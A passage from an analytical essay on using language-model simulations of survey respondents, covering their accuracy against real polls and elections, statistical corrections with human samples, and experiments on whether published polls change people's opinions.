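These conversions are rough, because the error on any one question is partly luck and the true shares differ between questions. But a client who judged THESEUS by its estimate of Trump's approval would badly overrate it on the other subjects. The overall error of 6.6 points corresponds to a sample of about 35 people, in line with the 23 to 49 that Bang and colleagues calculated for their best model.

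GPT-5.4 failed to predict opinion on the American operation in Venezuela because the operation took place after the model was trained. It also failed on some older issues, such as DC statehood, where party is a less complete guide to opinion. By contrast, thousands of published polls cover presidential approval, and Morris and colleagues report that party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95 percent of the variation in it.

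This makes the two good results less impressive than they look. Given the right mix of Democrats and Republicans, a simple formula can estimate Trump's approval quite accurately. THESEUS had the right mix because the researchers weighted it to match the political attitudes in their 15,000 interviews, which they also used as the benchmark. The model wasn't given the answers to the 16 questions, but the weights account for much of its accuracy on the strongly partisan ones. Verasight puts the cost of the interviews at 65,000 to 70,000 dollars.

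Two changes to the method helped. Step-by-step reasoning about each person reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. The other was an anchor, for which the researchers asked the model to research a topic and estimate the national percentages directly. They then moved the simulated total halfway towards that estimate by changing every person's probability *p* to *p*′ with the same constant *c*:

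log(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *c*.

Suppose two simulated people support a policy with probabilities of 90 and 30 percent, an average of 60 percent. If the direct estimate is 40 percent, the new average should be 50 percent, midway between the two. The adjustment lowers the probabilities to about 82 and 18 percent, which keeps their order and brings the average to 50 percent.

The anchor was especially useful for recent events. But if the model finds a published poll on the question in its research, the simulation will partly repeat that poll, just as it would if the model had memorized it.

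Morris and colleagues attribute 3.6 points of the 6.6-point total error to the traits they had to estimate and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. This subtraction is doubtful because the 3.6 points describe errors in the traits themselves, not their effect on the 16 answers, and because errors from separate sources do not normally add up this way. If the two sources were independent and had comparable effects, the squares of the errors would add, and the model's part would be about √(6.6² − 3.6²), or 5.5 points. The model may therefore be responsible for more of the error than the researchers suggest.

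### Fourteen Senate races

The June test used a benchmark that Verasight had collected itself. For its November report, Verasight forecast election outcomes that nobody could yet know. The company started with a table that divided the electorate into 21 million cells, one for each combination of traits. It adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification, then drew 1,000 personas for each state. GPT-6 Sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

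Both methods underestimated the Democrats in most of what follows, so it helps to separate the average lean from the differences between races. With the error measured on the margin between the two main candidates,

(root-mean-square error)² = (average lean)² + (spread around the lean)².

The third row of the table is calculated from Verasight's figures with this formula.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
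|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Spread around the lean (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

About two-thirds of the difference in squared error between the simulation and the polls comes from the simulation's larger lean. Once we remove the lean from both, the simulation's errors are only slightly larger than the polls'. Drawing more personas could not have lowered the simulation's error below about 7.7 points.

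Verasight measured the errors against preliminary returns from 5 November, two days after the election. Later counts can change the margins, but they are unlikely to change which method was more accurate, because any correction to a result affects both. If every margin moved one point towards the Democrats, the error would be 9.0 points for the simulation and 7.0 for the polling. With a one-point move towards the Republicans, the errors would be 7.6 and 5.9. The simulation would be more accurate only after a uniform shift of more than 7 points towards the Republicans.

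The simulation had most trouble with young voters, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who did not vote in 2024. GPT-3 also had trouble with independents in the ANES tests. Part of the difficulty is turnout. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) points out that pollsters never predict turnout perfectly because people are bad at forecasting their own behaviour, and that lower turnout in midterms makes this harder. A simulation must also predict turnout, but it can't ask people whether they intend to vote.

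### What 14 races can settle

The 14 races provide much less information than 14 separate elections would, because a national swing towards one party affects almost every race. A method that misses the swing will be wrong in the same direction in almost all of them. The midterms therefore provide close to a single observation of a method's average lean. In another year the swing might have favoured the Republicans, and a method with a Republican lean would have looked good.

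The spread of errors around the lean depends more on the individual races, but 14 races is a small sample for estimating it. The simulation's squared spread was about 1.4 times that of the polls. If we treat the errors of the two methods as independent, the ratio would have to exceed roughly 3 to be statistically significant at the usual level. The one-race difference in correctly called winners is no stronger as evidence. The result is therefore consistent with Verasight's conclusion that simulated voters did not match real polls, but also with two methods of about equal quality in a year that happened to suit one of them.

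Verasight had also built human data into the personas, through both the 2024 votes and Pew's party figures, so the comparison wasn't between a language model alone and surveys of people. A forecaster could have produced a forecast for every state without a language model by adjusting the 2024 results for the change in party identification. Only a comparison with such a forecast would show how much GPT-6 Sol contributed.

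The personas' dependence on earlier data may explain part of the lean. The 2024 electorate chose Trump, and people who didn't vote that year were among those the simulation got most wrong. Voters may also have moved towards the Democrats in the last five weeks, which would have made both the simulation and the polls less accurate. Both erred in the same direction, so averaging them equally would have left a lean of 4.75 points, worse than the polls alone. This is probably the test's most useful result for anyone who wants to use a simulated poll as a second opinion.

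Verasight sells surveys and contributed to the Voter Poll, a large 2026 survey of voters by the research firm SSRS, so it has a business interest in simulations failing. The effect of this interest is limited because the forecasts were fixed in advance, the pipeline is publicly documented, and the election results are public. Elections are also a favourable case for the method, since vote choice follows party more closely than most opinions do. Verasight used the same pipeline to predict answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, which was unpublished at the time. Those answers will test the method beyond vote choice.

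### Exaggerated and compressed differences

Pew found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, while Verasight, which compared its simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll, found that its simulation understated them. The correlation between simulated and real differences was 0.79, so the simulation usually got the direction right. But correlation doesn't show whether the differences are the right size, since it would be 1 even if every simulated difference were exactly half the real one.

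The conflict may be partly due to the form of the answer. A model that has to choose one answer for each person tends to choose the most likely one, even if it is only slightly more likely than the alternative. If a model states probabilities instead, it can indicate uncertainty, but if it is too cautious, its estimates for every group will be too close to an even split. In the invented example below, the cautious model's estimate for each group is halfway between the true figure and 50 percent.

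| | Group A (%) | Group B (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majorities on opposite sides** | | | |
| True support | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Likeliest answer for everyone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Cautious probabilities | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| **Majorities on the same side** | | | |
| True support | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Likeliest answer for everyone | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Cautious probabilities | 70 | 55 | 15 |

Verasight worked with probabilities in both its June and November tests, and we would expect a cautious model to produce compression. Pew's finding that some answers looked nearly universal resembles the rows in which everyone gets the most likely answer. Those rows also show that giving everyone in a group its most likely answer can inflate the difference between two groups when they have opposite majorities and erase it when they have the same one.

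Verasight's June simulation probably had another source of compression. Morris and colleagues used separate statistical models to assign party, ideology and 2024 vote, although these traits are closely linked. Suppose that half the people of a certain age, race and education are Democrats, half are Republicans, and 95 percent of each group vote for their own party. If a program draws party and vote independently, only 50 percent of the simulated Democrats will have voted for the Democratic candidate. A language model given such profiles will sensibly place many of these people in the middle. This would explain a pattern that the researchers found paradoxical. Their simulation pulled Democrats and Republicans towards an even split, but not Black voters, young people or college graduates, whose traits came from real census records.

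The accuracy of simulated responses also depends on the subject of the question. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on seven topics, including health, crime, employment and politics. The models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On questions about access to services and other lived experience, they could erase real differences. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in opposite ways on the same question.

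Pew's and Verasight's results are therefore compatible, but together they show that no fixed correction will work. Simulations exaggerate differences in some cases and understate them in others, depending on the topic, the model and the form of the answer, so a user needs human answers to the same question to know which correction to make. In Ratto's study, the models' answers when given personas from particular groups were less accurate than simply using the survey's overall average for every group. Accuracy was lowest for people with less education, low incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

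### Twins built from long interviews

Digital twins appear much more accurate when researchers know a great deal about each person. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and asked it to complete the General Social Survey as each person would. The twins matched about 69 percent of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81 percent of their own earlier answers. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's best-known result, an accuracy of 85 percent relative to the participants' own consistency. Twins given only demographic information reached 71 percent on the same scale.

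The public dataset Twin-2K-500 allows similar tests without interviews. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, preferences and other traits. In the researchers' first tests, "twins" that simulated these people matched about 72 percent of the answers that had been held back. People who answered the same questions twice matched 82 percent of their own earlier answers.

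The twins did far worse on new material. Toubia and colleagues (2025) put people from this panel and their twins through 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged 0.20, which corresponds to 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal information, and that information did little to improve estimates of the group's average. The researchers describe several distortions in the twins' answers, including stereotyping and excessive rationality.

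An accuracy of 85 percent is compatible with a correlation of 0.20 because they measure different things. If 80 percent of people answer "yes" to a question, a twin that says "yes" at random 80 percent of the time will match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent of people, without any information about them as individuals. If people repeat their own answers 81 percent of the time, the random twin's accuracy relative to that rate is 68/81, or 84 percent, although its correlation with the real answers is zero.

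The gap between 85 and 71 percent shows that the interviews added real information, so Park and colleagues' twins were doing more than guessing. But the interviews and the survey both covered people's lives and views on social issues, which makes the task easier than predicting a reaction to something new. A pollster also has to interview people before simulating them, and one who has spent two hours with each of 1,000 people could have asked them the survey questions too. The twins are therefore useful mainly for questions that arise later, and the evidence that they can answer those is weaker.

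Predicting the results of experiments may be easier than measuring opinion. Recht, who is sceptical of silicon samples in general, calls language models excellent at prediction and cites the economist Eva Vivalt's finding that they could forecast the results of preregistered trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. This is partly because experiments measure differences between groups. If a model overstates support by 10 points both among people who saw an advertisement and among those who did not, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts one figure from the other. A poll reports a level of support, so the 10 points remain. Studies that Toubia and colleagues cite show that models still tend to overestimate the size of experimental effects.

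### What vendors report

Companies have become more interested in simulated respondents because real interviews are hard to get. Morris and colleagues estimate that only 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. The polling company Gallup began researching the technology in 2026, and several smaller companies already publish accuracy figures for their products.

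StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* reports an average error of 3.3 points for the company's digital twins on "core behavioral surveys" about subjects such as shopping, sport and media. It considers 5 to 6 points typical of online panels of volunteers. The same page says that 19 of more than 40 test surveys, or 48 percent, had an average error below 5 points, so the 3.3-point figure describes subjects on which the product does well. The benchmarks were published surveys from Pew, Gallup and others. Some of these may have been in a language model's training data, in which case a small error could partly reflect memorization.

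A study led by researchers at the London School of Economics and supported by the company Electric Twin compared simulated survey results with those from 7,755 people surveyed through seven sampling services. The services included volunteer panels, a platform for paid online tasks, and recruitment through Facebook and Instagram. According to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*, the simulated results could fall within the range of the human ones. This is a reasonable test for a client who would otherwise buy one of those services. It is a weaker test of accuracy, because the range is wide when the human samples disagree. If seven samples put support for a product anywhere between 40 and 55 percent, a simulation that reports 54 percent is within the range even if the true figure is 42 percent.

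Customers could also mistake repeatability for accuracy. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research network's blog, describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. They used three methods to generate 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and collected three samples of people for comparison. Across 123 variables, the simulated samples could reproduce their own earlier results surprisingly well without reproducing people's answers equally well. A company that tracks its market this way could get a steady figure every week with no sign that it is wrong.

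## Correcting simulated surveys with human answers

A simulation's error on a particular question is hard to predict, but a pollster can measure it by interviewing some people on that question. The pollster simulates the same people, compares their simulated answers with their real ones, and adjusts the estimate for the whole population by the difference. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) trace it to the difference estimator, a much older tool of survey statistics.

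### The correction step by step

Suppose a pollster has profiles of 10,000 people who represent the population, perhaps from a census file, and simulates an answer for each. The pollster also interviews 500 other people from the same population and simulates their answers too. The corrected estimate is the mean of the many simulated answers, plus the mean difference between the real and simulated answers of the people interviewed:

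estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ).

Here *f* is a simulated answer and *y* is a real one. Suppose *N* = 10,000 simulated answers average 56 percent support for a policy. For the *n* = 500 people interviewed, the simulated answers average 57 percent and the real answers average 52 percent. The mean of *y* − *f* is therefore −5 points, and the corrected estimate is 56 − 5 = 51 percent.

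The result is 51 rather than 52 because the simulation predicts one point more support among the people interviewed than in the population. This suggests that the interviews happened to include slightly too many people of the kind who favour the policy, so the correction subtracts that point. Rearranged, the formula is 52 + (56 − 57) = 51. A constant error in the model cancels out. If the model overstated everyone's support by another 20 points, the estimate would be 52 + (76 − 77), which is still 51.

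### What the 500 interviews are worth

The precision of the estimate still depends mainly on the 500. On a question that splits the public about evenly, individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.50, so the typical error of 500 interviews is 0.50/√500, or 2.2 points. The correction replaces the raw answers with the differences between real and simulated answers. If these have a standard deviation of 0.45, the typical error falls to 2.0 points. The 500 interviews are then worth

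500 × (0.50/0.45)² ≈ 617

ordinary ones. This number is the effective sample size. It ignores the random error in the simulated part, which would reduce it to about 580 with 10,000 profiles and 613 with 100,000. But even with unlimited profiles, the effective sample size could not exceed 617.

To reach a standard deviation of 0.45, a simulation that predicts "yes" or "no" for each person has to match about 80 percent of individuals. The best models that Shor and colleagues tested fell short of this, matching 72 percent of answers about policies. At that rate, the differences between human and simulated answers would vary more than the human answers themselves, and correcting the simulation with 500 interviews would give only about as much precision as using 446 interviews alone.

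Statisticians avoid this loss by giving the simulation a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = *ȳ* + λ(*f̄*ₙₒₚ − *f̄*ᵢₙₜ),

where *ȳ* is the average real answer, *f̄*ₙₒₚ is the simulated average for the population profiles and *f̄*ᵢₙₜ is the simulated average for the people interviewed. With λ = 1 this is the first formula, and with λ = 0 it is an ordinary poll. At the best weight, and with plenty of profiles, *n* interviews are worth *n*/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. In the example with 72 percent agreement, the correlation is 0.44 if both real and simulated answers split evenly, and the 500 interviews are worth 620. With the correlation of 0.20 that Toubia and colleagues found for their digital twins, they would be worth 521.

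### Diet, living standards and the Supreme Court

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction on two American panels, which are surveys that return to the same people. In the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, about 8,500 people listed what they had eaten in the past 24 hours, and the researchers estimated average daily energy intake, which was 1,766 kilocalories. They also used two questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, each with fewer than 700 complete cases. One asked whether people's standard of living was better than their parents' at the same age, and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices kept their political views out of major decisions.

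They simulated the answers in four ways, using GPT-4o mini and three small open models, and corrected them with 100 human answers. The table shows averages over the three questions. The errors are percentages of the true average, not percentage points.

| How the models simulated people | Error without correction (%) | Error with correction (%) | Gain in effective sample size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
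| From demographic and similar traits | 55.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| From a persona based on earlier answers | 50.8 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| After training on earlier waves of the survey | 34.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| After training on other Pew questions | 86.2 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

(The gains are averages of the separate results for the three questions. The averages printed in the paper are slightly lower for the first and last methods.)

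The fall in error is large, but most of it comes from the 100 people's answers. The average weights on the model's answers were about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain average of the human answers, which has no systematic error even without a language model. The remaining errors are about as large as chance would produce. If answers about living standards had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average of 100 answers would typically miss the true average of 3.16 by about 3 percent. The living-standards average is a little odd because the researchers coded "not sure" as 6, one step beyond "much worse".

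The last column shows the language models' own contribution, which made 100 interviews worth 102 to 107. The largest gain for a single question was 14 percent, for diet. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the simulation full weight, every method lost precision, by an average of 32 to 43 percent.

Gains were similarly small in other tests. Wei and Zhu tried the correction on 83 questions from the General Social Survey and the National Health Interview Survey, using more than three million census records for each survey as the population profiles. The best language models increased the effective sample size by less than 3 percent on average, while conventional statistical models trained on earlier answers increased it by about 7 to 12 percent. The census records contain age, education, income and similar traits but nothing about politics, which limits how well any model can predict opinions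 from them. A language model can still be useful for a new question, because it doesn't need earlier answers to that question. GPT-5-mini predicted self-rated health about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 people's answers.

### Groups can get worse

A single correction moves everyone's simulated answer by the same amount, so it cannot fix errors that differ between groups. In the first section's invented age table, the groups' errors cancelled out in the overall result, so the correction would be zero and every group's error would remain.

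In the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues applied an overall correction and checked seven groups. The estimates improved for six of them, but the error for women rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. A pollster can avoid this by correcting each group with interviews from that group, but then the precision of each estimate depends on far fewer people.

It may be cheaper to measure the overall result accurately and use the simulation only for the difference between groups. If support for a policy is 12 points higher among simulated Democrats than among the simulated public, the pollster adds 12 points to the real public's figure. This works when the model's errors for the group and for the public are similar enough to cancel. Bang and colleagues found that their best model was worth 27 respondents from a group without this adjustment and 116 with it. When they put the real overall result in the prompt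 instead, the model was worth 163.

### Training the model or checking it

A pollster with 1,000 human answers can use some of them to fine-tune the model (train it further) and the rest to correct its output. Krsteski and colleagues tried different splits on the diet survey. The error was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. The gain in effective sample size was highest with 800 for fine-tuning, but it was still only about 2 percent.

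That gain is presumably relative to the 200 answers left for correction, since predictions this weak could hardly make 200 interviews as informative as 1,000. If so, the 200 would be as informative as about 204, and the pollster would have used 800 interviews for fine-tuning to gain the equivalent of four. To estimate one average, the pollster would do better to use all 1,000 answers directly. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the pollster can train on old answers or wants a better model for follow-up questions.

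The human answers used to fine-tune a model cannot also be used to correct its estimates. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 74 participants in a South Korean survey to estimate how accurate 1,392 others had rated claims about COVID-19. On a scale from 1 to 4, the others' actual average for false claims was 2.04. One model fine-tuned on the 74 participants' answers estimated 1.57, and correcting that estimate with the same answers raised it only to 1.58. The correction was small because the model had largely memorized those answers and so appeared to make almost no errors on them.

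For models that had not trained on the 74, the correction worked as intended. It moved the least accurate estimate from 1.77 to 2.12, but moved an almost perfect one from 2.02 to 2.11. All four corrected estimates were 2.11 or 2.12, whatever the prompt, which again suggests that the human answers largely determined the result.

### Choosing where to interview

Human answers are more valuable on some questions than on others. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) examined 68 questions from the Twin-2K-500 dataset and 133 from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. The best weight for the language model was zero on 26 of the Twin-2K-500 questions and 40 of the election study questions. This can happen when a model gives every simulated respondent the same answer, as GPT-5.4-mini did when asked whether vaccines are safe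 (all agreed). The two simulated averages in the formula are then equal and cancel out.

When every question got the same number of interviews, the correction reduced the mean squared error by 3.6 percent in the first dataset and 1.5 percent in the second. The researchers then gave more interviews to questions where the simulation was likely to be less informative. If the variance left after correction is *A*, the number of interviews should be proportional to √*A*, so a question with four times the remaining variance gets twice as many. They predicted *A* from the wording of the questions, using a model trained on past surveys. Allocating interviews this way raised the total reductions to 11.4 and 10.5 percent. The simulation was therefore more useful for dividing interviews among questions than for correcting the estimates.

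With very few interviews, it can be better to average the human and simulated results. Bang and colleagues count the simulation as *w* extra respondents:

estimate = (*n* × human result + *w* × simulated result)/(*n* + *w*).

The weights were chosen using six survey programmes and tested on a seventh. Combined with the simulation, 5 human respondents were worth as much as 29 without it, 20 were worth 43, and 100 were worth 123. The simulation adds the equivalent of about 25 respondents however many people the pollster interviews, so the gain is large for a sample of 20 and negligible for one of 500.

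Averaging simulated answers with human ones reduces the simulation's bias but does not remove it. If the simulation is 15 points too high and is given the weight of 25 respondents alongside 20 real ones, the average will be about 8 points too high. Such errors matter because the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

### What the human sample must be like

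The correction treats interviewees' answers as the truth, so any bias in them passes into the estimate. Wei and Zhu stress that it does not fix nonresponse. If the 500 interviews overstate support for a policy by 3 points because supporters are more willing to answer, and the profiles do not capture that willingness, the corrected estimate will overstate support by about as much. Answers that interviewees let a chatbot write would also distort the estimate.

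The interviews must also be recent. If a scandal breaks after the last interview, the correction will adjust the simulation to what people thought before the scandal. The people interviewed must also come from the same population as the profiles. A pollster who interviews online volunteers but simulates all adults will measure the model's errors on volunteers, which may differ from its errors on everyone else. Weighting can help, but only for differences the pollster has measured.

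### Borrowing from earlier surveys

Interviewing people on every new question is expensive, so researchers have tried to reuse old interviews. In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) compare simulated and real answers in earlier surveys, then shift and widen the interval for the new estimate to cover the usual range of errors. The method assumes that the new error comes from the same distribution as the earlier errors.

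They tested it on the feeling thermometers that Bisbee and colleagues had simulated, using 33 average ratings from 2016 to correct 33 from 2020. The corrected intervals contained the real average 97 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for intervals that treated the simulated answers as real. But the typical corrected interval was 30 degrees wide on a 100-degree scale. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, interviewing 6 to 13 people would give an interval about as wide.

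In a second test, Tan and Zrnic estimated presidential approval in four American regions. All the intervals contained the real figure, but for members of the president's own party they were 44 points wide on average. The real figures all lay between roughly 60 and 85 percent, so the intervals were less informative than past approval ratings would have been.

Another approach is to train a conventional model on survey data instead of using a language model. In *Survey Transfer Learning*, Amini (2025) trained a small neural network on the 2020 Cooperative Election Study and adapted it to the 2020 ANES, using traits that both surveys record, such as party, age and education. The network predicted unseen answers with up to 93 percent accuracy and did better than language models. This is a favourable setting, because party makes many American opinions easy to predict.

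Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, made a similar comparison in Taiwan. Despite the title, they worked within one survey, giving language models each person's answers to 28 questions and asking them to predict 14 others. The best language model was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for always guessing the most common answer and 58 percent for a conventional model trained on about 960 other participants. The language models fell furthest behind the conventional model on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, averaging 23 percent against its 56 percent.

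If pollsters have recently asked the same question, the old result is usually better than either kind of model. For 44 questions repeated within five weeks, Bang and colleagues found that the earlier result was worth 286 respondents. Simulations that didn't use the earlier result were worth 18 to 86 respondents, and averaging them with it improved on the earlier result alone by at most 1 percent.

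Using earlier human answers to correct a simulated survey is cheap and often accurate while opinion is stable. But if approval of a president drops by 8 points after the last human survey, that survey's result will be 8 points too high, and a correction based on the model's past errors will help only if the model's answers already reflect the drop.

### Influence that the correction leaves in place

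Correction removes the model's bias relative to what people now say, but it cannot show what they would have said if no model had influenced them. Suppose 50 percent of the public would support a policy if nobody had discussed it with a chatbot, and such conversations have raised support to 52 percent. If a simulation puts support at 57 percent, a perfect correction removes 5 points and gives 52. That is the public's current opinion, but it still includes the 2 points of influence. More interviews would only measure the 52 percent more precisely, so researchers need a randomized experiment to estimate the influence.

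*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends prediction-powered inference to predictions that change the outcomes they predict, and shows how to compute valid confidence intervals in that setting. The method still relies on a small set of real outcomes, and outcomes collected after people react to a prediction already include that reaction.

Correction can still weaken the feedback loop. If a publisher corrects every simulated estimate with new interviews, the model's 5-point error stays out of the published record, so later models cannot learn it from there. The record does include the 2-point shift, as an accurate measurement of opinion.

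## What people do when they are shown poll results

Most of the evidence on whether a published estimate changes opinion comes from experiments with ordinary polls. In the simplest experiments, some people see a poll result and others do not, and then both groups give their own opinions. More elaborate experiments build each new poll from the answers of people who saw the previous one.

### Showing each group the last group's answers

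Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues (2017), in *Do Polls Influence Opinions?*, ran this more ambitious version on a randomly recruited online panel in Norway. They asked whether measles vaccination should be mandatory for all children and whether Norway should accept more Syrian refugees than it had already agreed to. The survey software worked as follows:

1. It turned the first 10 to 15 answers into a pie chart of people who agreed and disagreed.
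2. It divided the next 425 people at random into two groups. One group saw the chart with the question, and the control group saw only the question.
3. It made a new chart from the answers of the people who had seen the old one.
4. It showed the new chart to half of the next 425 people, and so on until the survey closed.

Respondents knew that the chart came from earlier participants, but not how many. The first poll was deliberately tiny, to make a misleading result more likely. At each step, a control group answered without seeing a poll. A news event during the survey would affect both groups, so it would not be mistaken for an effect of the poll. If seeing a poll shifted people's answers, and those answers then shifted the next poll in the same direction, a gap between the groups would appear at the first step and then widen.

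In *The problem of feedback loops*, Arnesen found that support among people shown poll results did not differ significantly from support in the control group at any step, either for accepting more refugees or for mandatory vaccination. Overall, about six in ten people supported accepting more refugees and nine in ten supported mandatory vaccination. The first refugee poll happened to show only 40 percent in favour. Of the people who saw it, 52 percent were in favour, and of the next group, who saw the 52 percent result, 61 percent were. The first vaccination poll showed 93 percent in favour, and people who saw a vaccination poll agreed slightly more than the control group at every step.

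The design builds on an experiment that Jacobs and Campbell published in 1961. An accomplice gave a false answer, some participants shifted towards it, and later participants heard those answers in turn. The influence of the false answer disappeared after a few rounds.

### What the Norwegian experiment could have missed

Arnesen and colleagues do not report how small an effect they could have detected, but we can estimate it from the group sizes. With about *n* = 212 people in each group and support of *p* = 60 percent, the typical random difference between the groups is

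√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/212), or about 4.8 points.

A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual level of significance only if the effect is at least about 2.8 times its standard error, or 13 points here. That is roughly half a step on the seven-point answer scale that the researchers analysed. On vaccination, which nearly everyone supports, the threshold is about 8 points, but support could rise by only 10.

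The experiment is much better at ruling out a runaway loop, in which each point of error moves opinion by at least a point. The first refugee poll was about 20 points too low, so a runaway loop would have lowered support in the next group by about 20 points, a drop the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. The vaccination question was a weaker test because the first poll was only about 3 points too high.

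Combining all the steps would give roughly 2,700 answers per question and lower the threshold for refugees to about 5 points. But from the third step on, the refugee polls were close to the control group's real opinion, and an accurate poll gives people less reason to change their minds.

People who saw the vaccination poll did raise their estimate of how many Norwegians were in favour, and those who raised it tended to be more in favour themselves. Arnesen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a bandwagon effect. However, the survey asked for people's own opinion first, and someone who has just agreed with a policy may assume that others agree too. On both issues, 25 to 29 percent fewer people chose the neutral answer when they saw a poll. A poll can therefore lead people to take a side even if it barely changes the balance between the sides.

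### Opinions on policy

Arnesen and colleagues contrast their result with that of David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra (2014), who did find that polls changed opinions. Rothschild and Malhotra asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for three policies in a referendum: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements and using public money to pay for election campaigns. After some unrelated questions, each person read that the best available polls showed a certain percentage of Americans supporting the policy. The researchers had picked that figure at random between 20 and 80 percent. Participants then answered the policy question again, and at the end of the survey they learned the true figures.

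People who read that 80 percent supported a policy were on average 8.1 points more likely to vote for it than people who read that 20 percent did (95 percent confidence interval about 4 to 13 points). The published figures differed by 60 points, so support rose by about 0.14 points for each additional point in the published figure. At that rate, the 20-point error in the first Norwegian refugee poll would have shifted support by 2.7 points. Groups of 212 people would have had only about a 9 percent chance of detecting a shift that small, so the two experiments do not contradict each other.

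The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for campaign funding, and only the free trade result was significant on its own. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that the effect was largest for free trade because the issue did not divide Americans neatly by party, more people were undecided about it, and few knew what others thought. When they asked another group to guess public support for free trade, the median guess was exactly 50 percent. These explanations are plausible, but the difference between free trade and campaign funding is 10 points with a standard error of about 6, so it could be due to chance.

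The evidence that firm opinions are harder to change is stronger. For someone who started at 50 on the 100-point scale, reading 80 percent rather than 20 percent made an estimated difference of about 19 points. For someone who started at 0 or 100, the difference was roughly zero. Part of this contrast may be due to the scale itself, because a person who already answered 100 cannot go any higher.

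We can use the same rates to estimate the influence of a simulated poll. An error of 6.6 points, the average for Verasight's THESEUS simulation, would shift opinion by about 0.9 points if everybody saw the figure and believed it. If the error were 12.8 points, as on the simulation's worst question, and people responded as they did on free trade, the shift would be about 2.9 points. Unfamiliar subjects are a particular concern because simulations tend to be least accurate on them and people have the weakest opinions about them. Both estimates are probably too high for a real poll, since many people would never see it and others would have seen different figures. They also cover only the immediate reaction, because Rothschild and Malhotra asked for the second answer right after showing the figure and did not test whether the change lasted.

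### Votes with money attached

Survey answers have no consequences, so people may answer differently from how they would vote. To avoid this problem, Farjam (2021) had people vote on how to divide $1,200 between real organisations in *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*. The 1,113 American participants, recruited through a website for paid online tasks, voted on abortion and families, the environment, firearms, and immigration. Each issue had three options. Those for the environment were Greenpeace, the National Wildlife Federation and the Heartland Institute, which denies climate change.

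Farjam randomly assigned the participants to six groups of about 190. Three groups saw a poll before voting and three did not. The three groups in each set used different voting systems: majority rule, proportional representation, and proportional representation with a minimum share. On average, the polls shifted 7 percent of the votes to the most popular option, drawing from both the least popular option and the one in the middle.

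Farjam argues that Arnesen and colleagues may have found no shift because stated opinions often differ from real votes, particularly on politicised subjects. But Rothschild and Malhotra found a shift in answers that had no consequences, so real stakes cannot be necessary. Farjam's stakes were also small, at about 27 cents per vote. The number of participants may explain more of the difference in results. Farjam had over 500 people on each side of the comparison, who each voted four times, whereas a single step of Arnesen and colleagues' Norwegian experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a 7-point shift.

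Bischoff and Egbert's *Social information and bandwagon behaviour in voting* (2024) also reports strong evidence of a bandwagon effect when real money was at stake. The 418 participants voted on whether to keep some money or donate it to a charity. The researchers told different groups the true approval rates from different earlier sessions, to avoid inventing a poll.

Farjam and Loxbo (2024), in *Social conformity or attitude persistence?*, had people donate to organisations on opposite sides of seven of the most contentious issues in American politics and showed them opinion polls. Ideological moderates tended to abandon the minority side whatever the issue, while people with extreme views kept their positions. The polls also made people with minority views less likely to take part.

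These results explain why polls appear to move opinion more on some issues than on others. Even on contentious subjects such as abortion or guns, some people hold moderate views and can be swayed by a poll. How far the poll moves the average depends on how many such people there are.

### Polls chosen to favour one side

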